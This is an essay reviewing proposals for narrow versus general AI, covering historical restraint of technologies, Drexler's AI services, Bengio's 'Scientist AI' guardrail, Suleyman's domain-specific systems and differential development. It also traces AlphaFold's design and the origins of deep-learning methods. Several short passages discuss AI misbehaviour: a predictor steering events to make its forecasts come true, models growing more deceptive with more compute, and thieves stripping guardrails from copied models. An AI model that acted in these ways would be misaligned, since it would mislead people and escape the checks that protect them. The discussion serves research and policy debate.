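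This is a fair reply to the strong claim that nobody can steer technology, but it doesn't establish what the narrow-AI plan needs. Drago's other examples, such as the Moon landings and Google's decision to publish the transformer design, show people speeding up a technology, while the plan also requires holding one back. Solar power can replace coal because both produce the same electricity, but a protein predictor is no use to an employer who wants to replace an accountant. Renewable energy also needed decades of support, during which people kept burning coal. Drago warns that AI may leave much less time, since workers who lose their jobs can no longer pay for tools that would have kept them competitive.

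### Restraint with and without a substitute

The founders chose cases that suit their argument, and there are many others. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists dozens of technologies that governments or companies delayed or abandoned. Maas later expanded the list to about 160 candidates, many of which still needed proper study. Some are doubtful. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but weak batteries may explain it just as well.

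The founders' explanation of nuclear power suggests that restraint worked only where people had a good substitute. The evidence from the cases in both works is mixed.

| Technology | Substitute at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | Coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power | Regulation nearly ended it |
| Radiological "death dust" weapons | Other weapons | The US, UK and Soviet Union abandoned them |
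| Strong encryption in the 1990s | Weaker encryption | Restrictions collapsed within five years |
| British industrial machinery | Much slower hand production | Smugglers took the designs abroad |
| Nuclear weapons | For some countries, an ally's protection | Most of the 31 to 38 national programmes ended, but several countries have arsenals |
| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | Swords and bows | A ban lasted about 250 years |

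The first four cases fit the idea well. Nuclear weapons fit it in part, since some countries that gave up their programmes could rely on an ally's weapons. Japan does not fit, because guns had no good substitute in war. But the Tokugawa government had unified the country and restricted foreign contact, so for a long time it faced no rival that would punish it for doing without them. The Aztecs likewise had no neighbours with carts. Rivalry therefore seems to matter as well as substitutes, and there is plenty of rivalry in AI.

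Counting abandoned programmes can also mislead. The world is probably safer when thirty countries decline to build nuclear weapons, because it has fewer of them, but the restraint of thirty companies might achieve little if another built a dangerous general AI. The Verfassungsblog essay is cautious about AI for other reasons. Past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing during development, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. These conditions were weak or absent for AI in 2022, and companies now earn large sums from each generation of models.

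So the record does not show that restraint always fails, and the founders' own account of nuclear power implies that it can last where people have a working alternative. Whether people could do without general AI then depends heavily on how well narrow AI can replace it. The founders' essay on medicine was supposed to settle that question, so the argument from inevitability adds less to the argument from usefulness than it first appears to.

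The founders also concede that delay may be possible, and delay is most of what many supporters of narrow AI want. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller, a self-described technological determinist, draws a comparison with the end of the British Empire. Britain was bound to lose its colonies, but Canada left gradually and peacefully, while India's independence came with hundreds of thousands of deaths. Similarly, Keller argues, a society that reaches full automation later has more time to prepare, though delay also causes deaths when it holds up technologies such as self-driving cars.

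If several groups usually arrive at an invention at about the same time, there is also less reason to worry that narrow projects will give better training methods to developers of general AI, since another group would soon have found them. The founders' evidence would then suggest that general AI is harder to stop, but it would also give a charity less reason to fear that funding the next AlphaFold would bring general AI much closer.

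## Proposals to restrict something other than breadth

Aguirre and the founders of Mechanize disagree about whether to build general AI, but both treat breadth as central to the choice. Other writers think broad capabilities can be safe if people restrict something else, such as a system's goals or uses.

### General ability from many narrow services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, expects general ability to come from a collection of AI systems instead of a single one. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) calls this "comprehensive AI services". AI research is itself a set of tasks, such as writing code and running tests. As AI systems take over more of these tasks, research speeds up and produces more systems, each providing a service such as translation or engineering design. Some of these systems develop new services, so the collection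 can build what a customer needs if it doesn't exist yet, and in time it could cover almost any task.

Drexler would restrict the task each service performs, but not the knowledge it uses. A translation system works better with some knowledge of medicine and law, and in Drexler's view that knowledge is safe as long as the system's only job is to translate the text it is given. This limit is looser than narrowness, because training that provides such broad knowledge usually produces other skills too.

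The collection of services would be a general system, and Drexler agrees. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he called it "a general kind of artificial intelligence". *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler 2019), his slides for a workshop, equates general intelligence with the automated development of services. He denies only that the collection is an agent. He thinks of AI services as similar to a country's factories, which can together make almost anything but have no joint plan. A law that restricted only broad models could miss such a collection entirely, since each service in it might be narrow enough to be allowed.

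If the collection is general, many of the dangers return. The services could automate AI research, and they could also help a customer build a dangerous agent. Drexler lists the second risk, along with misuse by "bad actors", and he wants more research on whether the collection could start to behave like an agent. He argues that by the time anyone built a dangerous agent, the rest of the world would already have services of comparable ability to use for defence. That helps only if the defenders are already using those services when the agent appears.

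Drexler also expects competition to give people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. The chess and trading examples in Gwern's essay suggest the opposite, but they involve fast, repeated decisions, and a company can take longer to decide its strategy.

Since 2019, AI systems have come to do a growing share of AI research, as Drexler predicted. But general-purpose models do most of this work, and DeepMind has moved from separate systems towards a single one. This doesn't refute Drexler, who allowed for broad services as well as narrow ones, but it suggests that developers will not keep services separate just because they can.

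### Knowledge without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes building AI with broad knowledge but no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how strongly a system pursues goals, how intelligent it is, and what actions it can take. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may be very intelligent and still have no way to act on the world. The proposed "Scientist AI" would understand as much as possible about the world, including how people and dangerous AI agents behave, but would only explain and predict.

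It would have two parts. A world model would propose theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Instead of trusting the best theory, it would average over all of them:

P(answer | question, data) = sum over theories of P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose an AI agent wants to run a command on a hospital's computers. Under one theory, which is 90% likely to be right, the chance of harm is 0.1%. Under another, which is 10% likely to be right, it is 50%. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would report a risk of 0.1%, but the weighted average is about 5%, so the Scientist AI would block the command if the hospital had set a limit of 1%. Bengio and colleagues call this use a guardrail. They also want the system to help human scientists choose experiments and researchers build more intelligent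 AI safely.

Even a system that only makes predictions can influence events. A forecast of an election may change how people vote, so a forecaster could become more accurate by steering the result. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the AI what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect. They also plan to train the system towards a single correct set of probabilities, so that more computing power would bring it closer to the right answers. They argue that in current models, more computing power tends to bring more deception.

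The design has the same weakness as Karnofsky's tool. Someone could repeatedly ask the Scientist AI which action would best achieve a goal, carry it out and report the result, and the person and the AI would together act as an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe this loop and rely on guardrails, security and the law to prevent it. That is a reasonable answer for a careful company worried about hidden goals in its model, but a much weaker one against a thief who copies the model and removes the guardrail. The proposal therefore also depends on security good enough to prevent theft.

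Customers may also prefer agents. In that case, a company could sell agents and use the Scientist AI as a guardrail to check what they do. Bengio and colleagues hope that governments will find it easier to agree on limits if they can get many of the benefits safely. But the proposal would not slow the growth of general capability, and could speed it up, since developers of agents would want a more accurate model of the whole world.

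### Far beyond people in one field

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, comes closer to the narrow-AI plan. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) proposes systems that far outperform people but "tend towards the domain specific", with limits on their autonomy. He argues that every company and government in the world would have to contain an unlimited, self-improving system for ever, and says he has met nobody with a reassuring account of how to do it. He expects a series of specialised systems to be easier to control.

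Suleyman's main example is medicine. The *New England Journal of Medicine* prints difficult cases for its readers to diagnose, and Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, solved 85% of them. According to Suleyman, human doctors solve about 20% at most and order many more expensive tests. These are written cases, so the result is weaker evidence of how the system would do with patients on a ward. It is also unclear how narrow the system is, because Suleyman calls it an "orchestrator", which usually means software that directs other models, and he doesn't name the models. If they are general-purpose, MAI-DxO is a narrow product that depends on general AI.

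His other examples are even broader. One is a companion for everyone, which would help people learn, act and be productive. Such a companion would seem to need most abilities. Another is AI for clean energy, which would design batteries, help run electricity grids and contribute to fusion power.

Critics can also point to Microsoft's plan to build frontier (leading-edge) models, reported in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), which took the announcement as a sign that the company wanted to catch up in the race to AGI. Suleyman rejects talk of a race. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) quotes him calling it "a crazy suicide mission" to "accelerate at all costs", and reports that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability.

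Suleyman admits that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely. He wants companies and governments to coordinate in response, and hopes to encourage this by being open about his aims. This openness is a modest start, because he sets no measurable limit on breadth or autonomy that outsiders could check. If a rival's general system began to win customers, Microsoft would have only its own judgement to keep it from making its systems more general.

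### Changing the order of inventions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom doubted that anyone could prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but thought that people could influence which technologies came first. He named this approach differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, vaccines and sensors should arrive before biological weapons spread.

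The principle does not by itself favour narrow AI. Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to hasten, because people would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help them with other threats, such as self-replicating nanomachines. Someone who thinks general AI is the greatest threat could use the same principle to argue for delaying it.

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into advice for funders and regulators in *Differential technology development* (2022), recommending that they advance safety, defensive and substitute technologies first and sometimes delay risky ones. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), adds the option of halting them. Sandberg gives an example of each type in *Differential Technology Development*. A code lock on a nuclear weapon is a safety technology because it changes the weapon itself. New kinds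 of encryption are a defence against quantum computers, which may one day break most current encryption. Solar power is a substitute for coal, as narrow AI might be for general AI.

To use the principle, funders have to predict which technologies will reduce risk, and such predictions often fail. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers then used it in designing a stealth bomber. Sandberg expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies such as AI, because their uses in many sectors have a mixture of effects that is hard to foresee.

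Sandberg's reply is that a good project needs only one willing funder. If each of n funders independently has a probability p of backing it, then

probability that at least one backs it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 20 funders each have a 10% chance of saying yes, the project has about an 88% chance of going ahead. But the formula also applies to harmful projects that a few funders mistake for good ones. It explains why speeding up a technology is easier than stopping one, but it doesn't help identify which technologies should be sped up.

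In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the research group Forethought, argue only for speeding up beneficial uses of AI, not for slowing other uses. They want better AI for forecasting, negotiating, checking treaty compliance, screening for dangerous pathogens and researching AI safety. They think outsiders could bring forward the most profitable applications by only weeks or months, but neglected ones by many months or even years. Even a small speed-up could matter if, for example, a system for screening DNA orders came into use just before AI made it easier to design a virus.

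They would do this by collecting specialised data, writing performance tests, building scaffolding and persuading companies to set aside computing power. They leave out learning algorithms and most network designs, which are usually too general to speed up only one application. Even training a model to do well on a specialised test may improve its performance on other tasks.

Developing useful applications faster could also speed up AI in general. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) argues that some tools, such as negotiation software, are so far from core AI research that the money and staff they attract would have little effect on its pace. Automated safety research is a harder case, because progress in automating one kind of research may help to automate others. In such cases, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would weigh the benefit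 of having the tool sooner against what people could do with more time before powerful AI arrives. They don't estimate either, so two funders could accept their reasoning and reach opposite decisions.

Their plan does not require narrow models. Most of the tools could run on general-purpose models, and part of the work is preparing data and software for when those models improve. A charity could follow the plan even if nobody could build strong narrow AI, but it would have to accept that general AI would keep advancing.

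### Controlling use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would leave the development of general AI largely unrestricted and manage how people use it. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but slowly. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations then decide whether to adopt the products. Each stage can only move so fast, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades. They also expect people to stay in charge, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI.

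Their general answer to catastrophic risk is resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. For example, a hospital that can restore its records after a cyberattack is safer whichever model the attacker used. In a 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they called efforts to stop the spread of dangerous AI "brittle" because such efforts rely on a single point of control, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

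In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be roughly right about jobs in 2035 but thinks they ask the wrong question, because AI might change human life more than any earlier technology. Slow adoption also does not limit every danger. A hospital may take years to approve an AI system, but a criminal who wants help with hacking can start at once. Defences take time to build, and METR estimates that AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, so there may be less time to build them than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed in 2025.

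They reply that nobody can be sure how AI will develop, and that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They also accept that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and warn that if this continues, governments may later have to take harsher and less effective measures. The admission weakens their case a little, because although restricting general AI requires governments to act against strong commercial interests, resilience also requires action that governments have mostly failed to take so far.

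### Four disputed points

People who disagree about narrow and general AI often agree about the dangers. They part on four points, which evidence can help to settle:

1. Whether narrow projects feed general AI. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that well-chosen applications barely affect it, but a funder who expects methods, staff or money to spread would be more cautious.
2. Whether developers can build strong narrow systems without general ones. Aguirre's plan needs this to be true at least for the most valuable tasks, and so does any version of Suleyman's that avoids general models.
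3. How much of the benefit needs breadth. Aguirre thinks that specialised tools could provide most of what people want, while Amodei and the founders of Mechanize expect the largest gains to come from systems that can do whole jobs.
4. Whether anyone can hold breadth back in practice. Aguirre would try to do so by limiting computing power. The founders of Mechanize think that competition will defeat any such attempt, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that controls on the spread of AI would last.

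## What AlphaFold took from general machine learning and what it gave back

AlphaFold is a good first test of whether narrow scientific AI advances general AI. Supporters of narrow AI often cite it as an example to follow, and DeepMind also builds chatbots, so it could easily have reused a helpful idea from AlphaFold in them. DeepMind's researchers described AlphaFold's design in detail, so outsiders can trace most of its parts to their origins.

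### The folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of about 20 kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which strongly affects what the protein can do. Reading the letters costs only cents, according to *How is AI impacting science?* (Nielsen, 2023), but finding the shape in a laboratory routinely takes months. When *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described the second version of AlphaFold, experimenters had worked out the shapes of around 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

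An average protein could take roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, according to the estimate in Hassabis and Manyika, so no computer can try them all. Some researchers simulated the forces between atoms instead, but this took too much computation even for proteins of moderate size.

Others looked for clues in evolution. If two amino acids are far apart on the chain but touch once it folds, a mutation that makes one bulkier may stop the protein working unless the other becomes smaller. Across many species, the two therefore tend to change together, so a correlation between distant amino acids suggests that they are close together in the folded protein. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on this clue, though its network also has a good deal of geometry built in.

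### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts by using ordinary software to search databases for sequences related to the target protein, often versions of it in other species. The software lines these up in a table, called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row per sequence and one column per position. It also searches for similar proteins whose shapes are already known.

The network then works on two tables at once, the alignment and a table called the pair representation. The pair representation has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the target, so a protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 entries. Each entry is a list of numbers that encodes the network's current estimate of how the two amino acids relate, including how far apart they are. Earlier programs extracted a map of likely contacts from the alignment and then discarded the alignment. AlphaFold 2 keeps both tables and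 refines them together. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, a review of AI in structural biology, describes this as one of AlphaFold 2's new ideas.

The refining takes place in a stack of 48 blocks called the Evoformer. Each block passes information from the alignment to the pairs by comparing two columns across all the rows:

update to pair (i, j) = sum over sequences of (features at position i) × (features at position j)

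This is a learned version of the evolutionary clue, since the sum can pick up letters that change together. Information passes from the pairs to the alignment through attention, the operation at the heart of the transformer. In attention, each position takes a weighted average of the features at other positions. Language models use it to connect a word such as "it" to the noun it stands for. AlphaFold 2 adds a term from the pair table to the usual weights:

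weight of j for i ∝ exp(match between i and j + term from pair (i, j))

The weights for each position add up to 1. The extra term lets the network's estimate of which amino acids are close together affect which ones exchange information.

A table of separate distances can easily describe an impossible object. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C cannot be more than 11 apart. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) Each block therefore updates every pair using the other two sides of all the triangles that contain it:

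update to pair (i, j) = sum over k of (entry for i and k) × (entry for j and k)

Jumper and colleagues developed this multiplication to replace a form of attention that also works on triangles but needs more computation. Either one alone gave accurate structures, but the two together were more accurate, so AlphaFold 2 uses both.

The next part, the structure module, turns the tables into positions for atoms. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid triangle that can move and rotate freely. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way. The module then adjusts them in eight rounds that share the same weights, according to *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine*. The triangles need not stay joined in a chain, so the module can correct one part of the protein without moving the rest. The module uses invariant point attention, a form of attention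 that gives the same result when the whole protein is rotated.

During training, the loss compares the predicted and true shapes from the viewpoint of every amino acid in turn:

loss = average over amino acids k and atoms a of min(cap, distance between the predicted and true positions of a, as seen from k)

The cap stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the total. Measuring from each amino acid also trains the network to get orientations right and to distinguish a molecule from its mirror image.

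The network then feeds its output back in as input and repeats the whole calculation, a process Jumper and colleagues call recycling. For a difficult coronavirus protein, the predicted shape changed several times before settling, but for some other proteins the network found the final shape within the first few layers.

Known structures are scarce, so the researchers also found two ways to learn from sequences alone. They hid some letters in the alignment and trained the network to fill them in. They also used an already trained network to predict the shapes of about 350,000 proteins, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of three-quarters predictions and one-quarter real structures. To stop the new network from merely copying the old one, they made its task harder, for instance by giving it fewer related sequences.

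### The 2020 contest

In the biennial CASP contest, teams predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released, so nobody can fit a model to the answers. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, excluding the worst-placed 5% of each protein, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. AlphaFold 2's typical error was therefore less than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 ångströms. Nielsen reports that in the hardest category, winners during the 2010s had usually placed 30 to 50% of amino acids within a demanding threshold of their correct positions, while AlphaFold 2 placed about 87%.

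AlphaFold 2 achieved this with only 93 million weights, far fewer than a leading chatbot has, and fewer than 170,000 training structures. It could probably have learned from fewer structures. When the team behind OpenFold, an open-source near-copy, retrained their system on 10,000 structures, it performed about as well as the version trained on the full set. With only 1,000, it still slightly outperformed the first AlphaFold, from 2018. Jumper and colleagues credit the built-in geometry for AlphaFold 2's ability to learn so much from limited data. However, its accuracy fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives.

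### What AlphaFold 3 changed

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, drugs and other molecules. Some of the earlier protein-specific parts were poorly suited to this. The structure module, for example, had no natural way to represent a drug molecule, which is not a chain of amino acids. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024), Abramson, Adler and colleagues replaced that module with diffusion, the method behind many image generators.

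In diffusion, the training program adds random noise to the true positions of the atoms, and the network learns to recover the originals. Learning to remove a little noise teaches it chemical details, such as the angles between neighbouring atoms, and learning to remove a lot teaches it the overall shape. To make a prediction, the network starts from random positions and refines them step by step. Abramson and colleagues call their diffusion method "relatively standard".

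AlphaFold 3 also reduced the processing of the alignment to four small blocks and removed the rigid triangles, as well as the components that made AlphaFold 2 insensitive to a protein's orientation. Experiments with AlphaFold 2 had already shown that most of the structure module's complexity added little accuracy. AlphaFold 3 kept the pair representation and its triangle updates largely unchanged.

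Diffusion made AlphaFold 3 prone to hallucination, as chatbots and other generative models of molecules are. It sometimes predicted neat structures for parts of a protein that are actually floppy. The researchers fixed most of this by also training it on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold model, which showed such regions as long, open loops.

The broader system, AlphaFold 3, was also more accurate than strong specialised tools in all but one of the categories tested, and some of those tools predicted only how drugs bind to proteins. This slightly supports the critics of narrow AI, since one model for many kinds of molecule did better than separate models for each. But all of those molecules follow the same chemistry, so the result is little evidence of whether a protein predictor would also gain from training on novels.

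In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs introduced IsoDDE, a drug-design system more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how drug-like molecules bind to unfamiliar proteins. UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) describes an open-source model that designs new proteins instead of predicting the shapes of existing ones. The many proteins that switch between shapes as they work still pose problems, and CASP co-founder John Moult told Randolph that "a whole string" of such questions remains unsolved.

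### What came from where

| Component | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment of related sequences | Supplies clues from evolution | Biology |
| Pair representation | Tracks how each pair of amino acids relates | Made for proteins |
| Attention | Passes information between positions | Language and image models, with changes for proteins |
| Triangle updates | Help to keep distances consistent | Made for proteins |
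| Rigid triangles and invariant point attention | Build the shape in three dimensions | Made for proteins |
| Recycling | Repeats the calculation on its own output | Related to methods in computer vision |
| Hidden letters | Teach patterns in the alignment | BERT, a language model |
| Training on confident predictions | Uses sequences without known shapes | Image recognition |
| Diffusion, in AlphaFold 3 | Produces positions from noise | Image generation |

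AlphaFold borrowed most of its learning methods, while the parts made for proteins mainly describe geometry. It also borrowed more over time, as AlphaFold 3 replaced one of its predecessor's most specialised parts with a standard method from elsewhere. Even the first AlphaFold belonged to a generation of programs that treated protein structure prediction as turning one image into another, and those programs improved because computer vision did.

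AlphaFold's researchers needed ideas that other people had developed for text and images, but they did not need a general-purpose model. They copied BERT's training task of filling in hidden words, but AlphaFold 2 used none of BERT's weights and was not trained on English text. A limit on training very large models, meant to stop general AI, would have left that idea available, since BERT was tiny by today's standards. A much stricter halt that also stopped small experiments with language and images might have left AlphaFold without attention and diffusion.

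### Looking for exports

It is much harder to find ideas that passed from AlphaFold to general machine learning. Large language models with published designs, such as Llama and DeepSeek-V3, use attention over a sequence of text but have no triangle updates or rigid frames for amino acids. This isn't conclusive, because the leading companies keep their newest designs secret. But there is good reason not to expect such parts in a chatbot, since sentences have no three-dimensional shape for them to describe. Language model developers have also had a vast supply of text, so they have had less need to build in knowledge to make up for scarce data. DeepMind itself dropped several of AlphaFold's specialized parts from its next protein model.

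Recycling and training on confident predictions are better candidates for techniques that general machine learning could have taken from AlphaFold, because neither depends on proteins. Language-model developers do something similar to the latter when they train models on text that other models wrote and software filtered. But they didn't necessarily get the idea from AlphaFold, whose researchers had taken it from image recognition, where language-model developers could find it just as easily. At most, AlphaFold's success may have given other teams more confidence in an idea that was already public.

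Citation counts would not show how much AlphaFold gave back to general machine learning unless someone separated the papers that use its methods from those that only mention it. A paper on chatbots, for example, can cite AlphaFold as proof that deep learning works but borrow nothing from it. The software that plainly reuses AlphaFold's design, such as OpenFold and FastFold, also predicts protein structures. Abramson and colleagues describe many later methods built on AlphaFold 2's ideas, and these too are tools for studying molecules.

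AlphaFold has clearly given general machine learning data and a working tool, but its contribution to methods is less clear. DeepMind released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, which any developer can download and train on. Language models can also call AlphaFold as an outside tool. The data and the tool make general systems more useful to biologists, but they don't give those systems a better way to learn, plan or write software.

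### Treating proteins as text

Protein language models are based even more directly on work on text. A model in the ESM family processes amino acids as a language model processes words. Developers hide some of the amino acids in a sequence and train the network to predict them from the rest. To do this well, it has to learn regularities that evolution has left in the sequences, including those that reflect how the protein folds. AlphaFold 2 was also trained on a similar task, but only alongside its training on known structures. An ESM model instead learns from sequences first, and a second network then uses what it has learned to predict the protein's structure.

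In May 2026 Biohub (2026), a biomedical research organisation, released the latest version, ESMC, trained on about 2.8 billion sequences. A companion model, ESMFold2, predicts structures, and the two can help design proteins that bind to a chosen target. The release also included an atlas of predicted structures that vastly extends AlphaFold's, according to *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026).

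A protein language model such as ESM learns by nearly the same method as a chatbot, but it is trained only on amino acid sequences, so it is narrow and cannot hold a conversation. ESM is therefore stronger evidence than AlphaFold that developers can use a technique from general AI without building a general system. It also has less to contribute to general AI, because its method came largely from text research. A much more efficient way to train ESM might be an exception, since protein and text models are so alike that the improvement could well work on text too.

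Some developers now want to join the two kinds of system. In an interview quoted in 凤凰网's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质？* (2026), John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, asked how to combine machines that can read science and reason about it a little with systems that have superhuman skill at protein structure. A language model that calls AlphaFold receives only a summary of the result, which omits much of the detail about individual atoms.

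In November 2026, the Chinese start-up SimpleX released Tetra-1 Preview, a model that handles protein structures directly, as it does text, and alternates between reasoning in words and generating a shape. A biologist can ask it in ordinary language for the shape a protein takes when it does a particular job. In public tests on unfamiliar structures and on complexes of several molecules, it outperformed AlphaFold 3, IsoDDE and Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Opus 5.5.

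If developers of the largest models adopt this approach, protein prediction will become one more skill of general AI. That spillover would worry anyone concerned about biological weapons, because the same model could reason about a harmful protein and work out its shape. The added skill would not obviously make the model better at acting autonomously or at AI research, so its effect would be much smaller than that of an improvement in learning itself.

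### Where the people went

AlphaFold's staff have moved into general AI more directly than its methods have. 凤凰网's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports that DeepMind reassigned most of the AlphaFold paper's original authors in the year to July 2026. Some joined projects based on Gemini, and others moved to work on enzymes, nuclear fusion or genomics. Nearly a quarter of the paper's full-time DeepMind authors had left the company.

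Jumper's case is the clearest. Early in 2026 he and another author, Jonas Adler, joined Code Strike, a Google team formed to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding. Coding is a part of general capability that helps to automate AI research. In June Jumper announced that he was moving to Anthropic, and both companies confirmed that he was leaving DeepMind (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Adler and a third author, Alexander Pritzel, also moved to Anthropic. Anthropic works on drug discovery too, so these moves do not show how much of their time goes to general models.

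Oriol Vinyals, another of the authors, has joined a new company, Discovery Loop, with Google's former chief scientist, Jeff Dean. According to Fortune (2026), the company aims to automate research in machine learning as well as science and engineering. Hassabis stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive in August to take a role that Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) describes as closer to the science of AI.

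Many of the internal moves happened because DeepMind shifted from separate science teams to one general system. According to The Decoder, the company now also builds Gemini-based systems that help scientists and may eventually automate parts of their work. Some former AlphaFold staff may therefore still be doing biology, but with a general model as their main tool.

These moves do not prove that AlphaFold sped up general AI. Vinyals and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, were prominent AI researchers before they contributed to AlphaFold, and would probably have worked on general systems anyway. Jumper is more likely to be a real case of spillover, because he took charge of the team six months after finishing his doctorate and gained much of his experience of leading AI research there. But he and his colleagues spent years on proteins that they might otherwise have spent on chatbots.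 AlphaFold may have delayed their contribution to general AI before increasing it, and nobody can observe what they would have done without it.

DeepMind could move people from proteins to Gemini with an internal transfer. If a charity funded a similar project at a university, the researchers would have to leave for a company to make the same move. Many university researchers do, because the skills are much the same and the companies pay well. The charity could reduce this risk a little by hiring biologists who want to stay in biology, but it could not stop them from changing their minds.

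AlphaFold may also have been less likely than most narrow projects to produce new methods for general AI. Its team began in 2018, a year after the transformer appeared, and could adapt attention instead of inventing it. A group working on the same problem ten years earlier might have had to invent something like attention, and chatbot developers might then have adopted it from biologists. Protein researchers also had a large collection of solved examples and a precise measure of error, so standard training worked well. When solved examples are missing or not good enough, a narrow project may have to find another way to learn, as AlphaGo did by playing against itself.

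## Narrow problems that produced the methods of general AI

AlphaFold drew more on general machine learning than it contributed to it, but the reverse was true of several earlier projects. Researchers developed many of the main methods behind today's chatbots while working on a single task, such as sorting photographs, translating sentences or playing games, mostly between 2012 and 2017. These cases show that narrow work can advance general AI a great deal. They are weaker evidence of how often that happens now, because nobody had a general-purpose model then and the methods had to come from narrower work.

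### Sorting photographs

Around 2012, most computer-vision researchers thought that people had to design vision systems by hand. In the prologue to the 2017 reprint of their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

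Their own network, AlexNet, ended that argument. They trained it on about 1.2 million labelled examples and entered it in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

AlexNet's main operation, convolution, suited only images and similar data. It slides the same small filter across the whole picture, on the assumption that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern can appear anywhere. Other parts of the design were less specialised. Each neuron applied the function max(0, x) to its total input, which in one test made a network learn six times as fast as the usual function did. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made the network less likely to memorise its examples. Hinton's group, which included all three of AlexNet's creators, had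 recently invented dropout, and Hinton had already studied the max(0, x) function with another colleague. AlexNet's success drew attention to both methods, and the transformer used both five years later.

AlexNet probably had more influence by persuading researchers that a large network with enough data and computing power could beat careful hand-design. Ilya Sutskever, one of its three authors, later co-founded OpenAI.

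By 2015 researchers wanted deeper networks, but extra layers could make a network worse. When He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, went from 18 layers to 34, the error rate on single guesses rose from 27.94% to 28.54%. This was odd, because the deeper network could have copied the shallower one and used its spare layers to pass their input along unchanged. Training failed to find that solution, so He and colleagues made it easy to find:

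output of a block = input + (change computed by the block)

A block with nothing useful to add now only has to learn a change of zero. With these residual connections, the same increase in depth cut the error rate from 27.88% to 25.03%. A combination of such networks, with up to 152 layers, won the 2015 contest with an error rate of 3.57% on the five-guess measure.

The formula is not specific to images, and Kaiming He and colleagues expected it to help with "non-vision problems". Eighteen months later, "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, which has a residual connection around each of its main steps.

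### Translating sentences

In a typical neural translation program in 2014, one network compressed each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second network wrote the translation from that list. Long sentences lost detail. One program turned a doctor's "status as a health care worker" into the French for "his state of health".

In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio described a program that kept a separate list of numbers for each word of the original sentence. Before writing each new word, the program used attention to combine these lists, giving most weight to the words that mattered at that point. For networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75. Yoshua Bengio, one of the three inventors, now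 proposes the Scientist AI.

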